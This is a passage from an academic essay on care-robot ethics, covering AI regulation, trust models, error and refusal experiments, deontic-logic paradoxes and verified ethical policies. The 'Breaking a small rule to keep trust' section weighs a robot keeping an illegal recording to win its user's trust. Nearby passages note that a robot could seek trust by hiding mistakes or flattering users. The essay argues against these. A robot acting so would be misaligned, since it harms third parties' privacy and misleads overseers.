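The choice of proxy can affect when high-risk duties apply. The AI Act classes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice, as stand-alone high-risk systems. A dressing robot that detects distress this way to apply the exception to the curtain rule could therefore face those duties eight months earlier than one that relies on what the user says.

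Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Calinescu and colleagues describe its approach as applying each sector's existing laws to AI, with guidance from bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Care Quality Commission. For a care robot, the main laws are the UK GDPR, the Data Protection Act 2018, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 and, if the robot has a medical purpose, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. A British manufacturer that sells its robot in Spain must also comply with the AI Act, which covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market.

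Engineers can write these dates into the conditions of the rules, so that a duty starts to apply on the right day without a software update. They also need each robot's date of sale, because the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. Two identical robots in the same care home could therefore have different duties.

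## Trustworthiness

People may not trust a robot that obeys the law, and may trust one that breaks it. Trust is a person's attitude towards a robot, whereas trustworthiness is the robot's quality of deserving that attitude. In the Dagstuhl seminar report edited by Fisher and colleagues, the computer scientist Kerstin Eder notes that people can gain, lose and regain trust, but holds that a system's trustworthiness should be demonstrable. According to *Overtrusting robots*, trust requires people to judge whether they have enough evidence that an agent deserves it.

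Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Salehi Fathabadi, in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, describes a train control system that engineers can prove will never cause a collision under stated track conditions. Operators who cannot see why it makes its decisions may still distrust it, and their manual overrides then make the railway less safe. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, cite the opposite failure, a fatal Tesla crash on autopilot that they attribute to the driver's over-reliance. A care robot's user could make the same mistake if she left off her alarm pendant, believing the robot sees everything when it cannot see into the bathroom.

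### Competence and good will

*Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) divides trustworthiness into at least two parts. Bertram Malle, Andreas Matthias and Kai Spiekermann, who spoke at the Dagstuhl seminar, divide trust similarly.

| Author | Doing the job well | Being on the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Reliability: the robot works reliably and predictably. | Beneficiality: the robot is trying to help people, not harm them. |
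| Malle | Capacity trust: people see the robot as capable and reliable. | Moral trust: people see the robot as sincere and ethical. |
| Matthias | Trust in a process, which certification can produce. | Trust in values, which requires the robot's values to match the individual user's. |
| Spiekermann | Reliability trust: people feel disappointed by a failure. | Commitment trust: people feel betrayed by a failure. |

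Fisher's and Malle's accounts of trustworthiness match only roughly. For example, a robot might lie to a patient for her own good by telling her that her tablet is a vitamin. This robot meets both of Fisher's criteria, since it works predictably and is trying to help, but not Malle's, because moral trust includes sincerity.

Spiekermann's distinction explains why two failures with the same outcome can damage a relationship differently. If the robot misses a fall because a sensor broke, the user is likely to be disappointed. If it promised to respect her refusal and then calls her daughter anyway, she may feel betrayed, even if the call helps her. Spiekermann thinks reliability trust applies most readily to machines whose expected behaviour is precisely specified. The difficult questions concern commitment and unwritten expectations.

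Matthias holds that certification can produce trust only in a process, and he doubts that the technology industry's present economic structures allow trust in values. Fisher, by contrast, expects formal verification to increase confidence in both parts of trustworthiness, especially beneficial intent, because engineers can inspect a BDI agent's intentions. They could prove that a robot always pursues the goal "user safe" and could also discover a second goal such as "sell the premium service", which answers part of Matthias's worry. But they cannot learn from the program whether a particular user would rather be safe or be left alone.

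### Trustworthiness as a property of the whole system

In their certification framework, Fisher and colleagues call software reliable to the extent that it meets its requirements consistently, and they count justified overrides of a rule as part of this. If the robot's obligations already allow for such overrides, trustworthiness can be written as a property of the whole system:

in every run, always, for every action a: if O(a), then the robot does a by its deadline

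This formula is false if the robot neglects an obligation in even one run. Calling for help after each of its user's last twenty falls is not enough to satisfy it, because the formula also covers future falls. In the curtain case, the obligations conflict, so no robot could satisfy the formula as it stands. The formula must apply only to the obligations that remain after the designers have settled the conflict.

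The formula also omits predictability, since a robot could keep every obligation and still choose at random among the actions left open to it. A strict definition would be:

for any two runs in which the user has observed the same things so far, the robot does the same thing next

This requirement is noninterference again, with the user as the observer and everything she cannot observe as the secret. A robot that satisfied it could never tell her anything new, such as that there is a gas leak in a kitchen she has not entered. A more useful requirement is that she knows the robot's rules, even when she cannot see the facts that trigger them.

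Salehi Fathabadi sketches a definition that depends on the user as well as the robot:

trustworthy(action, context, user) = explainable(action, user's expertise) and predictable(action, task) and safe(action, constraints)

The same refusal could then be trustworthy towards a nurse who understands the explanation but not towards a confused patient. Salehi Fathabadi wants to define each predicate by behaviour that experiments have linked to human trust. This risks confusing trust with trustworthiness again, because a confident voice might raise trust without making the robot more trustworthy. The definition also lacks Fisher's beneficiality. For example, a robot that sends its user's breakfast times to the manufacturer every day, and explains this clearly to anyone who asks, is still explainable, predictable and physically safe.

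### Trust as a quantity

Huang and colleagues treat trust as a probability that changes with what a person observes. Their logic extends probabilistic temporal logic with operators for one agent's attitudes towards another. For agents A and B, a task p and a probability q, the main ones are:

- **Belief:** A expects p to happen with probability at least q.
- **Competence trust:** A expects p with probability at least q, provided that B adopts the most helpful intention open to it.
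- **Disposition trust:** A expects p with probability at least q, even if B adopts the least helpful of the intentions it might really adopt.
- **Strong dependence:** by A's lights, B can control whether the probability of p reaches q.
- **Weak dependence:** A expects a better result from B's choices than from the best of A's own.

Their example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and then either share the proceeds, so that each has 20, or keep everything. Bob is either an "investor", who will share if he thinks Alice is keen to invest, or an "opportunist", who will keep the money. Alice cannot tell which he is, so she gives each a probability of 1/2.

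Suppose that Alice has invested and p is "Bob shares". Both kinds of Bob can share, so her competence trust is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, meaning she is certain that he can. Only the investor kind of Bob will share, so her disposition trust is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, meaning she thinks he is as likely to share as not.

Actions change these numbers. Bob starts with a probability of 2/3 that Alice is "active", meaning that she invests nine times in ten, and 1/3 that she is "passive" and invests three times in ten. When she does invest, he updates by Bayes' rule:

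(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

Disposition trust is calculated from the intentions Bob might actually adopt, which Alice cannot observe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using her own estimates instead. In the example, she thinks an investor shares only three times in four, which would lower her disposition trust to 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

In the fall case, let p be "the robot calls within four minutes". A daughter may have competence trust close to 1 because the robot has a working phone connection. Her disposition trust may be much lower because she does not know what the robot will do if her father says no. If he cannot reach a phone himself, he depends strongly on the robot. Telling the daughter the rule about refusals would reduce her doubt, but testing the phone would not.

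The logic is harder to use than the example suggests. No algorithm can check every formula on every model, because trust depends on everything that has happened so far. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions that a computer can check, some efficiently. A designer would also need realistic starting probabilities, which have to come from studies of people.

### What errors and refusals do to trust

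Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) discuss the practical and ethical challenges of designing home robots that people perceive as safe and are willing to trust in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. In a related experiment that year, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, they compared a home robot that worked correctly with one that made mistakes. The mistakes lowered people's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness but had little effect on whether they followed its unusual requests. Questionnaires about trust may therefore poorly predict what people will do when a robot tells them to leave the house.

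More recent experiments measure trust over a series of events. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its gripper as if it held a piece it had failed to pick up. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, fell from 6.66 after a faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. It made no significant difference to trust whether the later failures were of the same kind or different kinds.

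When the robot misplaced or failed to grasp a puzzle piece, participants trusted it more if it apologised than if it carried on without acknowledging the mistake. Trust did not differ significantly between a vague apology ("Something might have gone wrong with me") and a precise one, although the robot also corrected the mistake when it gave the precise one. When the robot froze, apologising had no significant effect. The participants were aged 18 to 39 and the worst outcome was an unfinished puzzle, so the effects may differ in size for an older person who depends on a robot to get dressed.

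In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised with facial expressions and sound after errors in construction-style tasks. The apologies improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability and capabilities. After one failure, 90 per cent of participants were willing to let it try again, compared with 63 per cent after two. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite Nesset and colleagues' finding that a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response, so a care robot should not promise to catch every fall.

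A robot's refusal, unlike an error, raises doubts about whose interests it serves. In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called because it was helping a bystander leave the building, though the player could not see this. Half the players read "I'm busy", and the other half read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both cases.

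| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did not prevent the initial drop, but by the end the players who received it trusted the robot almost as much as before. The evidence has weaknesses. "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative, so its rudeness may explain some of the difference. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire, completed before and after the game, fell by similar amounts in the two groups (6.35 and 5.79 points), although only the first fall was statistically significant. The players' lives were also not at stake, and the robot had an unusually good excuse.

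### Breaking a small rule to keep trust

One user wants to keep a recording of a visitor past the legal limit because it includes her granddaughter's singing. She will probably trust the robot more if it agrees, and may trust it less if it deletes the recording. As an invented example, suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the robot is on her side. She expects a robot on her side to refuse such a request one time in five, and a robot that mainly protects its manufacturer to refuse three times in five. By Bayes' rule, a refusal lowers her confidence to 57 per cent, while compliance raises it to 89 per cent. A harmless refusal can therefore count as evidence of disloyalty. The visitor, however, may trust the robot more for deleting the recording.

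Her loss of trust could matter later. If she pauses the robot's sensors that night and then falls, nobody will call for help. The best argument for keeping the recording is that its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

chance of an emergency × drop in the chance that she lets the robot help × harm without its help > harm done by the breach

Many people would want a human carer to think this way. Fisher and colleagues quote Nicholas Negroponte's vision of a personal assistant that knows its user well enough to tell "a white lie on your behalf". The money game also offers some support, since it shows that an agent that values future trust can treat its partner better. In the original game's equilibrium, Alice withholds her money. Huang and colleagues describe a version in which Bob gains the equivalent of 5 dollars if he earns Alice's trust and loses 20 if he forfeits it. Sharing is then worth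 25 to him and keeping the money only 20, so in the new equilibrium Alice invests and Bob shares.

Bob, however, is generous at his own expense, while the robot would gain the user's trust at the visitor's. The best argument against keeping the recording is that this reasoning has no natural limit, since any favour to the owner might preserve some trust and a larger favour might preserve more. In *Defining trust helps robots behave*, Lahijanian mentions the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a robot joins its owner in a robbery for the sake of the owner's wellbeing. A robot that breaks rules whenever it judges that doing so is better is also harder to trust, since the next rule it breaks could be the one that protects its user's privacy.

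The law is unlikely to allow exceptions for emergencies that may never happen, since it does not always allow them for emergencies already in progress. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, because saving one life does not justify endangering another.

The case for breaking the rule also depends on refusals doing lasting damage to trust, and Webb and colleagues' results suggest that they need not if the robot explains them. The robot should therefore delete the recording, explain that it belongs partly to the visitor, and offer to ask him for permission before the deadline. None of these experiments tested a refusal on legal grounds, so this conclusion could change. The conclusion is also weaker when the danger is close, because trust initially fell sharply whether or not the robot gave a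 reason. If the user has a high fever and is about to switch the robot off for the night, the emergency is no longer hypothetical, and the robot's duty of care conflicts directly with the rule about recordings.

### A fifth obligation or a result of the others

If trustworthiness means meeting one's obligations in every run, a separate obligation to be trustworthy adds nothing. A robot that obeys legitimate orders, protects privacy, respects dignity and follows the law, with any conflicts between these properly settled, is already trustworthy. Scoring trustworthiness separately would count each failure twice.

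An obligation to be trusted would be redundant, and it could also do harm, because the robot could meet it by hiding its mistakes, flattering the user or keeping illegal recordings. Trust is a poor goal for the robot, but designers can usefully measure it, because a sudden drop may reveal a fault or a badly explained rule.

Still, the other four demands leave out part of what people mean by trustworthiness. A robot that fails to give a medicine reminder and says nothing has not necessarily disobeyed an order, disclosed anything, humiliated anyone or broken a law, yet its user has good reason to rely on it less. Malle's sincerity and Fisher's predictability both call for specific duties, such as admitting failures, giving reasons for refusals and making only promises that the robot can keep. Designers can write these as ordinary obligations:

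always, if the robot detects that it has failed at a task for the user, then O(within 1 minute (tell the user))

A robot becomes trustworthy mostly by handling the other demands well, but it also has a few duties of honesty that need their own rules. Those rules can conflict with the other demands. For example, if the robot admits in front of a neighbour that it missed a medicine reminder, it reveals that the user takes medicine.

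## Why conflicting obligations break ordinary deontic logic

When an undressed user orders the robot to open the curtains, two of its rules produce opposite obligations. Let c be "the curtains are opened". The order gives O(c), and the rule that protects the user's dignity gives O(not c). People often cope with such conflicts, for instance when they have promised to be in two places at once. But in the most widely studied logic of obligation, these two formulas make the robot's entire set of rules useless.

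### Two derivations

Standard deontic logic adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it three kinds of axiom and two rules of inference:

- Tautologies: every statement that is true by its propositional form alone, such as "c or not c", is an axiom.
- Distribution: O(p implies q) implies (O(p) implies O(q)).
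- No conflicts: O(p) implies not O(not p).
- Modus ponens: from p and "p implies q", infer q.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, meaning that it follows from the axioms alone, then O(p) is a theorem too.

Necessitation makes "c or not c" obligatory, which is odd but harmless, and logicians accept it mostly for convenience.

The contradiction takes four lines:

1. O(c), from the order
2. O(not c), from the dignity rule
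3. O(c) implies not O(not c), by the no-conflicts axiom
4. not O(not c), from lines 1 and 3 by modus ponens

Line 4 contradicts line 2. In propositional logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot can now derive conclusions such as that the user is both dressed and not dressed, or that it ought to call the fire brigade.

The obvious repair is to delete the no-conflicts axiom. Let q be any statement at all, such as "the robot throws the user's slippers out of the window". The remaining axioms and rules still give:

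1. O(c), from the order
2. O(not c), from the dignity rule
3. not c implies (c implies q), a tautology
4. O(not c implies (c implies q)), from line 3 by necessitation
5. O(not c) implies O(c implies q), from line 4 by distribution
6. O(c implies q), from lines 2 and 5
7. O(c) implies O(q), from line 6 by distribution
8. O(q), from lines 1 and 7

The damage is smaller than before, because the robot's beliefs about the room are unaffected. But q could be anything, so every action is both obligatory and forbidden. Logicians call this deontic explosion.

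In terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, O(p) holds when p is true in every acceptable world. The no-conflicts axiom guarantees that at least one world is acceptable. Without it, O(c) and O(not c) can both hold, but only if no world is acceptable. Every statement is then trivially true in all acceptable worlds, so every statement is obligatory.

Logicians have tried weakening the other principles. Some logics no longer combine O(p) and O(q) into O(p and q), some no longer extend an obligation to everything that follows from it, and some give up the principle that a contradiction implies everything. According to the encyclopedia, each of these changes also blocks harmless reasoning. Suppose the robot ought to bathe the user, and ought to warm the bathroom if it bathes her. The conclusion that the robot ought to warm the bathroom should follow, but in these logics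 it doesn't, even though the conflict about the curtains has nothing to do with the bath. Adaptive logics avoid this by suspending the standard principles only for the obligations that are actually in conflict.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a gentler restriction, which is to combine two obligations only if the robot could meet both. If a care plan requires a call to the nurse or the daughter, and the user has forbidden a call to the daughter, the two obligations together imply that the robot ought to call the nurse. But O(c) also implies O(c or q), which is compatible with O(not c). Combining them gives O(q), so the robot is again obliged to throw the slippers out of the window. Van der Torre and Tan prevent this by fixing the order of the steps. The robot first combines obligations and only afterwards weakens them into statements such as "c or q", so it never combines a weakened obligation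 with another one.

### The recording that should not exist

Standard deontic logic also fails when nobody has given incompatible instructions. Suppose a robot must not record visitors but has recorded one. It can remove the recording only by wiping its camera memory, which also holds images that a nurse uses to check for falls. The robot should wipe the memory if it has recorded a visitor, and otherwise leave it alone. The duty to wipe is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises from the violation of another obligation.

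Let r be "the robot records the visitor" and d be "the robot wipes its memory". Following a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, a designer might write:

1. O(not r): the robot ought not to record the visitor.
2. O(not r implies not d): it ought to be that, if it does not record him, it does not wipe the memory.
3. r implies O(d): if it records him, it ought to wipe the memory.
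4. r: it has recorded him.

The robot could have met every requirement by not recording. Yet lines 1 and 2 give O(not d), lines 3 and 4 give O(d), and these two obligations are contradictory under the no-conflicts axiom.

Rewriting the lines does not help. If line 3 becomes O(r implies d), it already follows from line 1, because "r implies d" is true in any world where the robot records nothing. For the same reason, line 1 implies O(r implies the robot posts the recording online), so the new formula gives no reason to prefer wiping to posting. If line 2 becomes "not r implies O(not d)", it follows from the fact that the robot has recorded someone, so it also adds nothing.

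Dropping the no-conflicts axiom brings back the explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes another, subtler problem, the "pragmatic oddity". The original four lines imply O(not r and d), so the robot ought to make no recording and also wipe the memory because of a recording.

Adding times solves this case, since the robot ought not to record beforehand and ought to wipe afterwards. But some contrary-to-duty obligations seem to have no before and after. For example, there should be no camera in the bathroom, but if there is one, it should have a cover.

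### Prioritised defaults

Horty (2012) builds a theory of reasons on default logic, which Raymond Reiter devised for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A default supports its conclusion as long as nothing stands in the way. The curtain robot would have two:

ordered to open the curtains → c

undressed → not c

An "extension" is a set of conclusions that applies the defaults as fully as consistency allows and adds nothing without their support, according to the review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The undressed user's order produces two extensions, one containing c and the other containing "not c". Horty offers two ways to derive obligations from them. If O(a) holds when a is in at least one extension, the robot has both O(c) and O(not c), but there is no explosion because no extension contains both conclusions. If O(a) holds only when a is in every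 extension, the robot has neither obligation.

If the designers give the dignity default priority over the order, only the extension with "not c" remains, and the robot ought to keep the curtains closed. Once the user is dressed, the dignity default no longer applies, and O(c) holds again if the order still stands. A default can also have a priority as its conclusion, so a designer could add one that ranks the order above dignity when distress is high. Another kind of default removes a reason altogether. For example, if the voice came from the television, the robot should disregard the "order", however highly it ranks orders.

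The designers must supply the defaults and the priorities, since the theory does not determine whether dignity outranks an order. In ordinary logic, new information never cancels an old conclusion. With defaults, any new fact or rule might cancel one, so engineers cannot check ten rules, add an eleventh and assume that the earlier results still hold. Cassano, Areces and Castro limit the departure from ordinary logic by adding prioritised defaults to standard deontic logic as a separate component.

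Contrary-to-duty cases need extra care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether Daniel Bonevac's related theory can distinguish an outweighed obligation from a violated one. The robot that kept the curtains closed had a stronger reason not to follow the order, whereas the robot that filmed the visitor broke a rule that nothing outweighed. A care company investigating the two incidents would need records that show the difference.

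### Ranking possible worlds

Dyadic deontic logics replace O(q) with a two-place operator, O(q | p), which means that q ought to be the case given p. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses as its main example a system in which O(q | p) holds when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true.

This handles the recording well. From best to worst, a designer could rank the worlds as follows:

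1. no recording, memory kept
2. no recording, memory wiped
3. recording, memory wiped
4. recording, memory kept

The best world overall contains no recording, so O(not r) holds. In the best world with a recording, the robot wipes its memory, so O(d | r) also holds. Neither obligation contradicts the other or the fact that the robot has recorded someone.

In the curtain case, the designer must rank the worlds in which an undressed user has given the order. If worlds with closed curtains rank higher, the robot ought to keep the curtains closed in that situation. The designer can reverse the ranking for worlds with high distress, and both conditional obligations then hold without conflict. If worlds with open and closed curtains rank equally, neither is obligatory and the robot may do either.

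A designer might also refuse to compare autonomy and dignity, on the ground that they have no common measure. The explosion then returns, because this system counts a world as best only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If worlds with open curtains cannot be compared with worlds with closed curtains, no world is best. Every statement is then vacuously true in all the best worlds, so everything is obligatory.

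The ranking is hard to supply, because ten yes-or-no facts already produce 1,024 combinations. It is also hard to get from conditional obligations to action. O(d | r) and r do not together imply O(d), because O(d) concerns the best worlds overall, and those contain no recording to remove. Many logicians therefore allow the inference only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it.

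Suppose a robot ought to film a visitor in low resolution if it films him at all. Without the restriction to settled conditions, the robot could acquire a duty to film him in low resolution merely by planning to film him. A recording that already exists is settled, so the duty to wipe it applies. But the user's state of dress is often not settled, since the robot can hand her a dressing gown. If a designer treats "undressed" as a fixed condition, the robot has to choose between two bad options when it could avoid the choice by handing her the gown.

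### What an agent can see to

A third response derives obligations from the actions open to the robot. Dominance Act Utilitarianism, an earlier logic by Horty, treats an action as the set of futures that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The agent "sees to it" that p if p holds in all those futures. Each future has a numerical value. One action dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and O(p) holds if every optimal action guarantees p.

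Here are some invented values for the curtains:

| Robot's action | Neighbour looks away | Neighbour looks in |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains | 2 | −5 |
| Keep them closed | 0 | 0 |

Neither action dominates, so both are optimal and the robot has no obligation either way. If the user cared less about daylight, so that the 2 became −1, keeping the curtains closed would dominate and O(not c) would hold. If she were so distressed that closed curtains scored −8 in both columns, opening them would dominate and O(c) would hold. The two obligations can never hold together, because with finitely many actions at least one is always optimal, and it would have to leave the curtains both open and closed.

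Contrary-to-duty obligations need no separate rule. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) describes a car behind a slower one on a road with oncoming traffic. The car ought to stay in its lane, but if it pulls out anyway, the values of the futures still open to it produce a new obligation to get back within two time steps. The recording robot would acquire its duty to wipe the memory in the same way.

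Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, apply the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. The rules are supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. They formalise four of the six rules and leave out two as too vague, including the one on taking care where visibility is limited.

One driving rule is that right of way is "given, not taken". A natural encoding is that each car ought to see to it that it does not proceed or that everyone else has given way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to ensure A or B, and A has become impossible, it ought to ensure B. A car sliding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so it would have to make all the other cars give way. They therefore rewrite the rule so that a car does not proceed unless someone has granted it right of way, and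 give the group of cars a joint duty to grant it to one of them. This does not fully solve the problem, since by the same theorem the sliding car still ought to ensure that someone has granted it right of way.

The same problem arises for a care robot that ought to keep the curtains closed unless the user agrees to open them. If the curtains jam open, the logic implies that the robot ought to ensure that she agrees, which is an obligation to pressure her.

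Under another result, a formalisation of the Mobileye rules permits a car to facilitate an accident between other cars. The rules do not hold a car responsible for such accidents, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret this as permission to refrain from refraining from facilitating one. In the logic, refraining from refraining from an action is the same as doing it. The car might, for example, brake repeatedly until the car behind brakes too and a third car hits that one. The rules do have this gap, but the proof treats facilitating an accident as guaranteeing it, even though the third driver might still stop in time.

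Two of the rules are also in tension. A car must not take right of way, but when changing lanes it need not wait for ever for a perfect gap. The 2020 paper treats the lane-changing rule as an obligation not to insist on waiting, and shows that both rules can hold only if every optimal action leaves open a future in which the car takes right of way. The car must later avoid that future. The 2021 paper makes the lane-changing rule a permission, which removes much of the tension because a car that always waits then breaks neither rule.

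Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker that tests whether a controller has a given obligation, rather than whether it meets one. They applied it to a published design for highway driving. The car had no obligation to avoid collisions forever, because another car could always hit it, and the logic imposes only obligations that an agent can meet whatever others do. In a modified design, giving a high value to yielding produced an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they changed the values so that refusing to yield was also optimal, this obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively.

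The designer must therefore supply the available actions and a value for every future, and small changes in the values can create or remove obligations. The logic also makes side effects obligatory, because it requires anything that is true in every future of every optimal action, even if it had no effect on the values. For example, if keeping the curtains closed also shades the houseplants, a robot that ought to keep the curtains closed also ought to shade the houseplants.

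### Comparing logics with a proof assistant

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues present, lets designers try out different deontic logics on the same problem. It represents each one inside higher-order logic, a very expressive language in which formulas can refer to properties and functions as well as to objects. An obligation becomes a statement about worlds:

O(p) is true at world w if p is true at every world v that is acceptable from w

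Existing software can then reason about it, including Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with access to many automatic provers, and model finders, which search for a situation in which a set of formulas is true.

A LogiKEy project has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory, and the application. For the curtains, a designer could enter O(c) and O(not c) in standard deontic logic and use a prover to derive the contradiction. In this encoding, the no-conflicts axiom follows from the assumption that every world has an acceptable world. Deleting that assumption would let the prover derive O(q) instead. The designer could then replace the logic layer with the dyadic logic, restate the rules as conditional obligations, and use a model finder to search for a ranking that satisfies them.

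Any answer LogiKEy produces about the curtains depends on the logic, rules and facts the designer supplies. The designer must also show that each encoding matches the original logic. The 2019 library included standard deontic logic, two dyadic logics and early experiments with a logic that computes obligations directly from "if a then b" rules. Horty's defaults and Dominance Act Utilitarianism were not listed among the implemented logics, so comparing all the responses would have required further work.

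The other drawback is that no algorithm can settle every question in higher-order logic, so a prover may run indefinitely. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often does not hinder experiments, and many simpler logics remain decidable when encoded this way. An engineer can also wait or rephrase the question. But Benzmüller and colleagues envisage such a reasoner checking a machine's proposed actions before the machine carries them out. A care robot that used one would need a fallback in case no answer came in time.

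### Representing a conflict and settling it

A logic represents a conflict if O(c) and O(not c) can both hold without making everything else obligatory. It settles the conflict if it yields a single obligation for the robot to act on. Horty's defaults can do either, depending on whether the designers have supplied priorities. A ranking of worlds or a table of values settles the conflict before anyone writes it down, so the losing obligation never appears.

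The overridden obligation can still be useful, because the robot may be able to meet it once the user is dressed. If the same pair of obligations keeps appearing in the robot's records, the designers can also see which rules to reconsider.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a conflict from a dilemma, in which neither obligation overrides the other. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and whose child is choking has a conflict but no dilemma, because everyone agrees that the child comes first. People do not agree on whether a robot should obey an undressed adult who orders it to open her own curtains. A robot that only records both obligations leaves the curtains as they are, so in practice it disobeys her whenever they are closed.

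## Settling conflicts by ranking or weighing

A care robot that has recorded two conflicting obligations about the curtains still needs a way to choose between them. Its designers can rank the obligations, so that the robot fulfils the higher-ranked one. They can also give each one a weight, so that the robot picks the action that violates the lowest total weight of obligations.

### Ethical policies

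Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, define the ethical policy by which ETHAN, the BDI agent for unmanned aircraft, ranks its plans. As Dennis and Fisher restate the definition, a policy consists of:

- a finite set of principles, each a condition that the agent considers it unethical to break or to let fail
- a total order on the principles, so that for any two of them either one is worse to violate or both are equally bad.

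The agent then compares plans by the number and gravity of their violations, using a procedure from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues. The agent finds the gravest rank at which two plans have different numbers of violations and prefers the plan with fewer violations there, regardless of violations at lower ranks.

Dennis and Fisher write f4 > f3 when violating f4 is less unethical than violating f3, so the "greatest" principle in their ordering is the least important. Below, "a outranks b" means that violating a is worse than violating b, and a higher number means a more serious violation.

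Reading a ranking in the wrong direction can be dangerous. In one scenario from the earlier paper, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and damage itself and the runway lights, turn right and endanger a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft crossing ahead. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as gravest, at 4, and damage to the aircraft itself as least grave, at 1, so the agent turns left. The printed program reverses the four numbers, so a machine that ran it while still treating 4 as the gravest rank would drive into the manned aircraft.

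### The emergency landing

In Dennis and Fisher's account of the landing study, an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its policy has four principles, from gravest to least grave: not to harm people (4), not to harm animals (3), not to damage itself (2) and not to damage property (1).

| Landing site | Principle at risk | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | First |
| Empty public road | Property | Second, tied |
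| Field with overhead power lines | Property | Second, tied |
| Field containing people | People | Last |

The policy cannot choose between the road and the power lines, because both put only property at risk. The earlier paper avoids this tie with a finer list of ranked concerns: people (5), critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the rule against low flying (2) and the aircraft itself (1). Landing on the road violates concerns 4 and 2, while landing among the power lines violates 4, 3, 2 and 1. The road is preferred because both sites violate concern 4 but only the power lines violate concern 3.

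The researchers used model checking to vary which of the four sites were available. The aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available, and its other choices also matched what they wanted. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes two further searches. One used unnamed plans with every combination of violated principles. The other fixed the plans and varied whether they worked, in a scenario where an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the agent's evasive turns. The earlier paper reports that this search covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property. In every search, the agent chose the least unethical plan available.

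The 2016 paper adds that the agent does so to the best of its beliefs. If the planner labels a field of sleeping campers as empty, the aircraft will land on them without violating the property the researchers proved. The searches also assume the order of the principles, so they provide no evidence that animals should outrank the aircraft.

### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) implemented Asimov's laws on a physical robot. The laws rank preventing harm to people above obeying orders, and obeying orders above the robot's own safety. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but do not recommend them as a real code of ethics.

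Their governor is a separate program between the part of the robot that proposes tasks and the part that moves its limbs. It simulates each proposed task. If every task would leave the person too close to danger, it generates three more, each of which sends the robot to a point where it can intercept the person. It then compares the tasks on three measurements, in this order:

1. how far the person ends up from danger
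2. how close the robot gets to the place it was told to go
3. how far the robot ends up from danger.

Each measurement has a threshold, and two tasks that both meet it count as equal. With the danger threshold at 1.5 metres, for example, a person two metres from the hazard counts as being as safe as one three metres from it, so the robot chooses according to its orders. Setting the thresholds is therefore an ethical choice too. Bremner and colleagues point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger makes it more likely to protect itself.

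An earlier version of the robot combined the measurements into a single score. Bremner and colleagues dropped the single score because people find such scores hard to interpret and arbitrary numbers give a model checker too many cases to search.

They proved three properties, one for each law. If the robot chooses one task over another, then:

- the rejected task would not have kept the person safer
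- if the rejected task would have followed the order better, it would have put the person in more danger
- if the rejected task would have been safer for the robot, it would have followed the order less well or put the person in more danger.

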